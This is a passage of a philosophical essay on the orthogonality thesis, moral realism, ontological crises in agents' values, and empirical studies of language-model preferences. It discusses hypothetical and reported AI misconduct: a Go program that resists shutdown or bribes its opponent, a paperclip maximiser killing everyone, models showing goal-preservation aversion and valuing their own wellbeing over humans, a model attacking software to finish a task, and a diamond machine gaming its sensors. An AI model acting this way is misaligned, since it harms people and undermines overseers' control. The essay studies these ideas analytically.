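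Both sides also appeal to the record of human scientists. Armstrong observes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few leading scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. But many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and did not need great intelligence to see what was wrong with Hitler. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) quotes Aaronson's further worry that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice cannot regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. That does not follow, since knowledge can improve someone who already cares about other people by correcting mistakes about what helps or harms them.

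**Would the discovery motivate the agent?** Many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate under certain conditions. Michael Smith makes an exception for people who are practically irrational, and a superintelligence might be irrational in his sense while planning extremely well. Even a motive that is always present can be too weak. A keeper might want to spend its oil on a rescue but want more strongly to save the oil for the lamp.

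Dung grants the strong version for the sake of argument and still thinks the conclusion fails. He draws on a standard problem for internalists, the amoralist. An example is a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice but has no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges acts to be right or wrong, perhaps because the professor does not fully grasp what the words mean. They can treat a superintelligence in the same way. If it states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will conclude that it never made a genuine moral judgement, but it will still have killed everyone.

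The argument therefore depends on what it takes to "discover" a moral truth. If theoretical understanding like the professor's is enough, intelligence may well provide it, but such understanding need not motivate. If discovery requires a judgement that motivates, we need a reason to think intelligence alone would produce one, which is what the argument was supposed to show. A realist could still hold that a full grasp of moral truth motivates any mind that achieves it. But that would be a substantive claim about minds, and internalism does not support it if internalism is only a view about what counts as a moral judgement.

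### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) raise a different problem with the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. They reconstruct the argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities at a higher level, whereas the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

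They then consider giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and an agent that far exceeds people in every mental ability should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful, because a chess program's reasoning is limited to the game, and it would have to consider the wider situation to become dangerous.

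Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary program that plays Go. In the usual stories, such a program can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why it could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first kind of thought and exclude the second.

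Häggström replies that the program can have the second kind of thought. It can consider whether some things are more important than Go, but if it measures importance by its own goal, it will conclude that nothing is, because intelligence consists partly in avoiding false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He accepts that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goals. He is unsure how often it would, and he expects that it would rarely change them, for the same reason that the paperclip maximiser would not.

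The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't judge its goal by some more fundamental standard of value. Häggström answered that such an agent would never have been a true maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that intelligent agents can have fixed final goals.

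Häggström seems right that the case for worrying about AI does not depend on an ambiguity. A machine can be dangerous if it plans well in the wider world, and it can be able to reflect on its goals without ever using that ability to change them. Dung makes the same distinction when he grants that a superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher in the world and still not care about morality. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, but think anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it.

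They also rightly point out that people sometimes revise what they care about after reflection. Dung offers two replies. The first is that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This seems doubtful, since hunger strikers put a cause ahead of food. The second is that machines may differ from people here, because training can set their goals by a process independent of their reasoning. This is more plausible, but it means that evidence about people cannot settle the matter.

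Intelligence might also leave an agent's final goals only partly free. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a reflective agent's goals moving through a space of possible goals until they settle. They could settle at almost any point under the orthogonality thesis and at only one under the argument from moral truth, but there could also be a moderate number of such points. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is another intermediate view, on which agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that change with intelligence and values that do not.

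### Petersen's paperclip maximiser

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show how even a paperclip maximiser might reason its way to ethics. His argument has five steps:

1. Programmers cannot fully specify the goal in advance. Do staples count as paperclips? Do clips 20 nanometres long count, or clips that nobody will ever be able to use because all the paper has become paperclips?
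2. The machine therefore has to learn what its final goal is. It cannot test its answers against a further goal, because that would then be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that it looks for coherence, meaning the best overall fit between its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal.
3. A coherent agent makes plans that its later selves will carry out. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a later self and a distinct descendant, so it has to treat both as continuing its own project.
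4. Its human designers stand in the same relation to it as it stands to its descendants. It will therefore consider what they intended, and conclude that they wanted paperclips that people could use.
5. Its designers got their goals partly from others, and again there are no sharp lines. The machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which, Petersen suggests, plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

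The first two steps identify a real difficulty for the view that an agent starts with a precise final goal and reasons only about means. The fourth step is much less convincing. Children often learn exactly what their parents hoped they would become and still become something else. A machine that is unsure what its goal means would have reason to consult its designers if it wanted to do what they had in mind, but searching for coherence would not obviously give it that desire. The machine could also ignore its designers and still settle on a perfectly coherent interpretation.

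Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also accepts that his argument may not apply to very simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, a machine might maximise the number of such objects without needing to learn anything more about its goal.

### What current models prefer

Large language models now provide some evidence about how goals vary with intelligence. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and reversed the order of the options to reduce the influence of wording. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an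 average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that a language model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew larger. Smaller models more often had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles goal preservation, but the experiment did not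 show models resisting any actual attempt to change them.

More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models' developers trained them on overlapping data, so the similarity may not be evidence against orthogonality. Some of the preferences also did not look like moral progress. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

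The same group also deliberately changed the preferences of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This suggests that developers can alter a model's stated preferences without changing its size, though a test of orthogonality would also require comparing its general abilities before and after training.

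### Whether the preferences guide action

Later researchers have questioned how much these preferences explain. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found the same coherent choices in seven models. They then gave each model writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared work done for an outcome the model ranked highly with work done for one it ranked low. Work done for the highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done with a direct instruction to try hard beat work done from the same prompt without it 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect it.

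This is good evidence that models do not work harder for the outcomes they choose in a questionnaire. It is weaker evidence that they have no real preferences, since they may not have believed the sponsor existed, and even a conscientious person might write equally well for a favourite charity and for one they cared little about.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence in a different way. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the share of comparisons that three models of increasing size passed.

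| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better when given time to reason, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one. The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure. Even so, the results cast doubt on the claim that values become steadily more coherent as models grow.

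Both sets of critics worked with answers to hypothetical choices or with promised rewards. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes the preferences that models state from those they reveal when they believe a choice is real. It cites Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences, and Huang and colleagues, who found that different models state nearly identical values but often behave in ways that conflict with them.

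A gap of this kind could have serious consequences. For example, a model might say, when asked, that attacking a stranger's software project would be harmful, but attack one anyway to help it finish a task.

Such a model would resemble Dung's amoralist, who gives the right answers but ignores them. Alternatively, the model might not have applied its judgement during the task, or the goal of finishing might have outweighed it. A strong internalist could add that the model never made a sincere moral judgement. On any of these explanations, its ability to recognise harm would not have ensured that it avoided causing it.

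### Evidence for a possibility

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what could exist, so one clear example of a highly intelligent agent with a bizarre final goal would establish it for that goal. Failing to find one among existing models would prove little, because they are a small and unusual sample. A few companies trained most of them on similar text for similar purposes. Even if all of them were kind, a cruel one might still be possible. The preferences that researchers measure also may not be final goals.

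Evidence from models bears more directly on what developers are likely to produce and on how hard it is to combine intelligence with a given goal. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward defined by its developers, who can choose from very many rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have become very skilled at collecting points by moving in circles for ever without progressing in the game, so competence does not always correct a system's goal.

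Dung leaves open whether this independence extends to much broader abilities. A system can learn to play a video game from almost any reward that arrives often enough, but it might learn to do science or run a company only from a narrower range of rewards. If developers found that training a system towards certain goals always prevented it from acquiring such abilities, they would have strong evidence against the strong form of the thesis. The weak form could still be true, because an agent with those goals and abilities might be possible even if nobody could train it.

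## What happens to values when an agent's picture of the world changes

Under the orthogonality thesis, an agent can keep a final goal while it learns. But the agent has to state its goals in terms of things it believes exist, and it may later learn that they don't. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A lighthouse keeper's ontology might contain ships, sailors, oil and a lamp, and each of the keeper's values is about some of these.

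The news about satellites changed only a probability, not that ontology. By contrast, suppose a believer wants above all for her dead mother's soul to be at peace, then becomes convinced that nobody has a soul. She would now give zero probability both to the soul being at peace and to its being in torment, and she could not work out from her old values how good or bad a world without souls is.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the term "ontological crisis" for this situation, in which an agent's goal may have no clear meaning in its new model of the world. The reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives the clear human example of a believer who loses faith and then has to rebuild a set of preferences to suit the new view. She might stop caring about souls, decide that what she loved all along was her mother's character, or go on wishing that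 there were souls, and nothing she has learned rules out any of these responses.

### A machine that wants diamonds

*Ontology identification* describes a machine built to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, since diamond consists of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, so the machine's model treats carbon as a basic kind of object with no parts. When the machine learns nuclear physics, its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic carbon.

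The common-sense view is that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and that the machine should go on making diamonds. But a general rule that would get it to do so is surprisingly hard to write. If a machine could only represent universes built from basic atoms, its best explanation of the new evidence would be an enormous computer, itself built from basic atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and would place no value on the diamonds we can see.

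Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, whose definition stays the same when its model of physics changes. But a machine whose goal is to see diamonds can hold a picture of one in front of its camera. De Blanc similarly rejects this approach because people who build a machine care about what it does to the world, and sensor readings are only a stand-in for that.

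Even the common-sense answer leaves some cases undecided. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, which make it heavier. The old definition of diamond doesn't settle whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts, because the people who wrote it didn't know about neutrons. *Ontology identification* compares this with the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees. People formed the category "person" with whole human beings in mind, then learned that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. We could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide whether our concern for persons extends to the chimpanzee.

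### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc tried to write a rule for carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one. The rule works for models with a finite number of hidden states, in which the agent acts, the state changes and the agent receives a sensor reading.

1. Describe each model with matrices. For each action x, the matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.
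2. Look for a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes the other way. Despite its name, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse.
3. Judge the maps by how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, an agent could translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the sensor readings should match too.
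4. Choose the two maps that make the total mismatch as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

5. Give each new state s the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability: U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r), summed over the old states r.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices.

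De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program produced the map in the second column below. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc did not try, standing in the second cell.

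| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal the result is what most people would expect. The agent should walk to the right end of the longer corridor.

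The second goal shows where the method is arbitrary. An agent that wanted to be in the second cell now gets about half the satisfaction from standing in the third, which is the middle cell of the new corridor. The calculation treats this cell as a gamble with even odds of being the old second cell or the old third, although the agent knows exactly where it is and only lacks a view about how much such a cell is worth. The number 0.503 comes from the shape of the two corridors, not from the agent's reasons for wanting to be in the second cell.

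The first goal has a similar but less obvious difficulty. In the old corridor, the right end was also the cell three steps from the left end. These are different cells in the new corridor, and the old utility function does not indicate which of them the agent cared about. De Blanc grants that, at a stretch, the agent might reasonably stop one step short of the end. His method selects the end because the agent's sensors can detect it.

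He also calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it takes too much computation for large models. The search found several different maps that no small change could improve, and he reports the best result from ten runs. Measuring mismatch in another way, or giving sensor readings more weight than movements, might have produced a different map and so a different set of values.

### Concepts that carry over

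De Blanc opens with an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent thinks of temperature as the movement of atoms, but then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. This may be one of the easier cases, because Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved that some concepts are certain to reappear in another agent's model, and temperature is one of their main examples.

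They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separate chunks of gas in a container. Each explains the predictions with hidden quantities, which may be quite different. Alice's quantity is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Once she knows the quantity, learning about one chunk tells her nothing more about the other.
- She can work out the quantity from either chunk alone.

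Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. If Alice's quantity meets them exactly, Bob can calculate it from any hidden quantities of his own that also account for everything the two chunks have in common. Bob's quantities must contain whatever the chunks share, and temperature is something they share, because Alice can read it off either one. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if each chunk by itself is enough to determine her concept, because Bob might use the complete state of either chunk as his hidden quantity. Small departures from the two conditions lead only to small errors in the translation.

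An agent that values a natural latent therefore has a good chance of finding it again in a better theory of physics. But natural latents do not always exist, and the agent may value something that isn't one. Even when the theorem shows that the concept can be found in the new theory, it gives the agent no reason to keep valuing it.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a rule for that further step. It imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of them despair because they think science has shown that there is no such thing as heat. Arbital argues that their despair rests on a value judgement that physics does not support, that heat is worth caring about only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe. It recommends that, by default, when something we value turns out to be made of certain parts, we should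 feel about the parts as we felt about the whole.

This seems sensible, but Arbital acknowledges that consistency does not require it. A person who stops caring about warmth altogether is as consistent as one who now values moving particles. The rule also needs supplementing when one valued thing turns out to be two, as it would for people who had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers as the same thing.

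It helps the believer even less. Heat and diamonds turned out not to be basic, but she now thinks souls do not exist at all, so there are no parts to which their value could pass.

### The crisis people do not notice

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) suggests that everyone who accepts modern physics is in a position like the diamond machine's. In everyday thinking, people treat themselves, other people and mere matter as the basic categories of the world, and their values are framed in the same terms. Someone who wants a friend to be in less pain pictures pain as a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. A person can be selfish just by treating one object in this picture differently from the rest, whereas a machine that represented the world as particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was made of.

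Dai also describes a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is defined for coins, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot stops working.

People continue to function after they study physics. Dai's explanation is that they keep their old model of the world, along with their values, and consult physics for particular purposes. This works well now, but it might not if people could make many copies of themselves or merge their minds, because the everyday categories of self and other would no longer clearly apply. Dai takes seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to translate human values into a new model of the world, in which case some despair would be justified.

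Some of Dai's readers doubted that there was any crisis. One remarked that learning about atoms had not made it harder to eat apples. Another argued that human values already apply to the physical world, because one process forms a person's mental picture of the world and another judges that picture, so together they assign a value to physical situations. This reply works well for familiar situations, but the process that forms the picture did not develop to deal with merged minds and may give no definite result for them.

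Dai disagrees with the usual view that losing faith in God is a clear case of ontological crisis, because a world of people and matter is much like a world of gods, people and matter in which the number of gods happens to be zero. But one reader pointed out that if avoiding God's displeasure took absolute priority, the believer's other preferences had hardly ever affected a decision. After the loss of faith, those preferences have to guide every decision, and they may be poorly ordered.

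*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared Hindus, Westerners, lay Buddhists in Tibetan and Bhutanese communities, and Tibetan monastics. The monastics denied the continuity of the self especially strongly. They also feared death significantly more than any other group, and were the least willing to give up a slight extension of their own life so that someone else could live longer. Nichols and colleagues had predicted that, because of their beliefs about the self, the monastics would fear death less and be more generous.

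This result fits Dai's suggestion that people can adopt a new ontology without connecting their values to it. But it is only one comparison between groups, and monastics differ from other people in many ways besides their view of the self, such as perhaps thinking about death more often. Buddhist teaching also usually denies only an *unchanging* self, which leaves a changing person who can still be afraid.

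### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, used ontological change in 2024 to argue against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She proposed instead the obliqueness thesis, that minds do not divide neatly into beliefs and values. On this view, greater intelligence therefore tends to change an agent's values, but does not lead all agents to the same ones.

Her argument from ontology is that intelligence and goals are connected, because more intelligent agents tend to have more accurate ontologies and agents state their goals in terms of their ontologies. Wanting paperclips, for example, comes most naturally to a mind of roughly human ability. A much simpler mind has no concept of a paperclip, and a far more advanced one may see paperclips as an odd way to group particles.

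She also draws on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Bets on statements that can be neither proved nor refuted are never settled, and different versions of the method can end with different probabilities for those statements. The probabilities still change as the computer runs for longer, because they have to fit with everything else it has worked out. Taylor thinks values may behave the same way, in which case thinking would affect them without fully determining them.

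In response to Taylor's post, Dai pointed out that if advanced agents can still end up with different values, which values they have matters as much as ever. Taylor replied that people have less influence over the outcome than they hoped, because only a translation of their values will survive, and it will differ from the original. Dai also thought that Taylor's failure to find a satisfactory way of translating values was very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor answered that old theories in physics do not fit exactly inside new ones, so any translation has to distort something. Finding the translation that distorts least would require choosing how to measure distortion, and that choice would be more like a preference than a requirement of reason.

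That answer describes de Blanc's method well, since his result depends on the measure of mismatch he chose. It is less convincing for temperature and other concepts that meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, where the translation exists regardless of the measure chosen. How oblique values are may therefore depend on what they are about. Another critic complained that a theory of obliqueness is useless unless it specifies the angle. Taylor had guessed that values are about three degrees away from full convergence, but she admitted that the question behind this estimate was unclear.

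### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor's other main argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a keeper thinks a storm tonight is as likely as not. Lighting the lamp has a utility of 10 if the storm comes and 0 otherwise, and saving the oil has a utility of 4 either way. A second keeper thinks the storm is more likely but cares less about what happens if it comes. We can construct this keeper by doubling the probability weight on a storm, rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1, and halving every utility that applies if the storm comes.

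| | Storm | Calm | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First keeper's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Light the lamp | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Save the oil | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second keeper's probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Light the lamp | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Save the oil | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |

Both keepers light the lamp, and their agreement is not a coincidence. Doubling a weight and halving the matching utilities cancel out, and the rescaling divides every expected utility by 1.5, which leaves their order unchanged. The keepers also make the same choice if both learn the weather in advance, lighting the lamp for a storm and saving the oil on a calm night.

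The construction works only if each outcome reveals which world is actual. The second keeper gives saved oil a utility of 2 after a storm and 4 after a calm night. If the outcome were "a full oil tank", the same in both worlds, a utility function could give it only one number, so the second keeper could not exist.

The machine that could only imagine basic atoms is an extreme case of this. It gives universes without basic carbon a probability of zero, but it would behave the same way if it considered them possible and assigned equal utility to everything that could happen in them.

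Taylor argues from this duality that we should doubt that an agent's values are independent of its intelligence, since nobody expects its beliefs to be. She considers this argument weaker than some of her others, and it does seem to prove less than she wants. An engineer could store a machine's probabilities in one file and its utilities in another, and let evidence alter only the first. The two would remain separate even though a different pair of files would produce the same behaviour. The duality does show that we may not be able to distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values by its choices alone, which makes it harder to estimate the values it holds from what it does.

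Abram Demski discussed related ideas earlier in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*. He argued largely that we can think of an agent as having an expected value for every event without a utility function that produces those values. An ontological crisis might disrupt such an agent less, because it could attach its values directly to events like a friend's recovery without having to define them over the basic contents of the universe. It would still have to decide how to value events that its old model could not describe.

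### Goals given by description

Some goals seem to leave the details to be discovered. Suppose a hospital's machine has the final goal of giving its patients whatever is healthy. It believes that a month in bed is healthy after an operation, then learns that this makes patients weaker, so it starts getting them up within days. Its final goal has not changed, but what that goal requires depends on the facts.

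Two machines that wanted patients to have whatever is healthy would increasingly agree about treatment as they learned more medicine. This is a kind of convergence, but it does not threaten the orthogonality thesis, because a machine that wanted patients to have whatever is *unhealthy* could learn the same medicine and use it to choose harmful treatments.

How far an agent can use facts to work out what to do depends on how much the description of its goal has already settled. Imagine that a superintelligence had arrived when slavery was widely accepted, and that its makers had asked it to promote the prosperity of mankind. If they had instead asked it to follow the customs they approved of, it would have permitted slavery. Given the goal of prosperity, it might notice that enslaved people are part of mankind and are not prospering. But if "prosperity" meant total output, the misery of the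 enslaved would count only as far as it reduced production, and the machine could not learn which meaning to use by studying the economy.

A value can also survive a change of ontology if its object is defined by a description. *Ontology identification* considers defining diamonds for a machine as the causes of pictures of diamonds, or as things bound to four similar things, so that the definition does not mention basic carbon. The believer could also have defined what she cared about by a description. If she cared about whatever makes her mother the person she was, she can keep caring about it after learning that it is a pattern in a brain, but she can't if she cared about an immortal substance. She may never have asked herself which she meant, and she can't settle it just by learning that there are no souls.

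### Meeting something new

An agent may also encounter things that its values have never covered. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that agents with limited minds must therefore sometimes form new values. No one is born knowing everything the world might contain. New methods of contraception, for instance, raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that people had not needed to answer before, and space travel raises others. Ammann concludes that someone who faces a truly new situation can take a stance on it only by changing their values.

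Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change: a person may replace a value, add one or refine one. Someone who took honesty to mean saying nothing false refines that value when they come to think it also rules out misleading people with true statements. A change is real only if it could have gone another way. This matters because an opponent may say that the later value was latent all along. Ammann replies with the example of a child who hates violence, who might grow up to be a pacifist or to support a strong state that keeps the peace by force. If experience decides between these, the early feeling did not already contain the adult value.

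Another objection is that only shallow values change, to serve deeper ones that stay fixed. A man who learns to love poetry may simply have found a new source of pleasure. Ammann answers that we can invent such a deeper value whatever the person goes on to do, so the explanation predicts nothing. Even if we knew that the man seeks pleasure, we could not predict whether he will take up jazz.

This is a fair complaint about explanations of human behaviour, but it does not show that no agent could have a fixed final goal. The argument from new situations also seems weak, because a rule can cover cases that nobody had in mind when adopting it. Someone who wants there to be less pain already has a stance towards undiscovered animals, if those animals can feel pain. New situations force a change in an agent's values only when those values do not apply, or apply in several ways that conflict. This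 is common for people, who care about many particular things. An agent with one very general goal would meet such cases less often, but it would still meet one if it found that pain, like carbon, came in kinds it had never distinguished.

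## Choosing values, and what limits the choice

An agent that learns that pain comes in several kinds may be unable to tell from its old values which kinds to care about, so it has to decide. Some philosophers think that all of an agent's values depend on decisions like this one, and that no fact about the agent or its circumstances can take the place of such a decision.

### Sartre and his student

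The French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre held the best-known version of this view. He used the word "facticity" for whatever is given about a person, such as a body, a past and a place in society. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), he argued that everyone has to work and die, and that people are born into different positions, such as slave or baron. Such facts limit what people can do, but everyone still has to take some attitude towards them, and not choosing is also a choice. For example, someone may have a nervous temperament without having chosen it, but Sartre denied that this makes anyone a coward, because cowardice is the act of giving way.

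His main example is a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father was inclined to collaborate. His mother lived only for him. He could stay with her or try to reach England and join the Free French forces. He would certainly help one person by staying. If he left, he might help a whole nation, but he might also get stuck in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office.

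The student understood all this and still did not know what to do. Sartre argued that nothing he could consult would settle the matter:

- **Moral rules.** "Love your neighbour" does not specify whether the neighbour is his mother or the soldiers. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means does not help either. If he stays, he risks treating the soldiers who fight for him as means, and if he goes, he risks treating his mother as one.
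- **Feelings.** The student proposed to stay if he loved his mother enough. But the only proof that he loves her enough to stay is that he stays, so he cannot use the strength of his love to justify staying.
- **Advice.** Some priests supported the Resistance and others collaborated. By choosing a priest, he would largely choose the advice.
- **Signs.** Sartre knew a Jesuit who had grown up poor, been unlucky in love and failed a military examination. The man took these failures as a call to the religious life, but he could equally have decided to become a carpenter or a revolutionary.

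Sartre therefore told the student that he was free and had to choose.

The argument about feelings goes too far. A son who has already given up a great deal for his mother has good evidence that he loves her, whatever he does next. But this evidence would not answer the student's question, because he would still have to decide whether he should act on the stronger feeling.

Sartre denied that such choices are whims, and compared them to painting. Nobody can specify in advance which picture a painter ought to paint, yet people can judge whether the finished picture is coherent. He also thought that people who choose for themselves choose for everyone, so that a man who marries commits all of humanity to monogamy. Sartre gave little argument for this, and his example of the student makes it hard to believe. If a second student in exactly the same position had made the opposite choice, Sartre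 would have had no grounds for calling either mistaken.

### Hare's test, and the fanatic

R. M. Hare argued that logic requires people to choose for everyone. He agreed that people have to decide on their own moral principles, but held that they cannot apply a principle to others and exempt themselves. In his view, if I judge that I ought to do something, I prescribe that anyone in exactly similar circumstances should do it, even if I am the one who suffers.

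In his example, A owes money to B and B owes money to C, in a country where creditors may send debtors to prison.

1. B would like to send A to prison, and wonders whether he ought to.
2. If he ought to, then anyone in his position ought to do the same. C is in that position, so C ought to send B to prison.
3. A moral judgement is a prescription, so B can sincerely accept this only if he is willing for C to do it.
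4. B isn't willing to go to prison. He therefore has to give up the judgement that he ought to send A there.

Hare thought the argument would work even if C did not exist, because B would have to imagine himself in A's place. To do this, B has to know facts about what prison would be like for A, and picture it vividly. But the facts alone do not entail the conclusion. B gives up the judgement because he does not want to go to prison, and he could also avoid the argument by making no moral judgements at all.

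The hard case is a fanatic, such as Hare's imagined Nazi, who thinks that all Jews should die and sincerely accepts that he should die too if he turns out to be a Jew. He applies his principle consistently and may have no false beliefs. Hare at first admitted that argument could not move such a person, but he expected real examples to be rare, since most Nazis relied on falsehoods or failed to imagine what their victims went through.

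Hare later offered a stronger reply. He argued that people who fully grasp what someone else is suffering will want, as strongly as the sufferer does, not to suffer it if they were in that person's place. A consistent chooser then has to weigh everyone's preferences together, and the fanatic's ideal can win only if his desire for it outweighs the desires of all his victims, which is very unlikely. But this reply works only if the fanatic agrees to treat his ideal as one preference among many, and he does not see it that way.

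Hare's test therefore works best on people who are unwilling to suffer for their principles. A paperclip maximiser that would let others melt it down to make paperclips passes the test easily.

### The regress

The fanatic has chosen a principle and applied it without error. To criticise his choice, we need a standard for choosing principles, and any such standard seems to be another value.

The same difficulty arises for an agent that tries to choose its own values. Suppose the lighthouse keeper has to decide whether to care more about the lamp or about sailors. It might reason that lives matter more than beautiful lights, but this is also a value. If the keeper chose that value, it needed a further standard for choosing it, and so on. This chain of standards must end in a value the keeper never chose, end in a choice made for no reason, go on forever, or form a circle in which the keeper's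 values support one another.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks the series ends in something the agent did not choose. He argues that someone with no settled ends would have nothing to deliberate with, and that any decision they made would be arbitrary. Cohen (2008), in *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity*, calls this the prevailing wisdom but rejects it, defending "radical choice", a free choice that is ultimately based on nothing. People can pick between options when they have no reason to prefer either, as shoppers do with identical tins of soup. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, who studied such cases, suggested that at the deepest level people can only pick in this way.

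Cohen thinks picking can still give a person values. If he grabs odd socks in the morning, he doesn't mind, because he didn't intend to. But he does intend what he opts for, so it comes from his own will and has some value for him. This may show that people are responsible for what they pick, but it doesn't show that their picks are worth caring about, just as taking a tin from the shelf doesn't show that its brand is the best.

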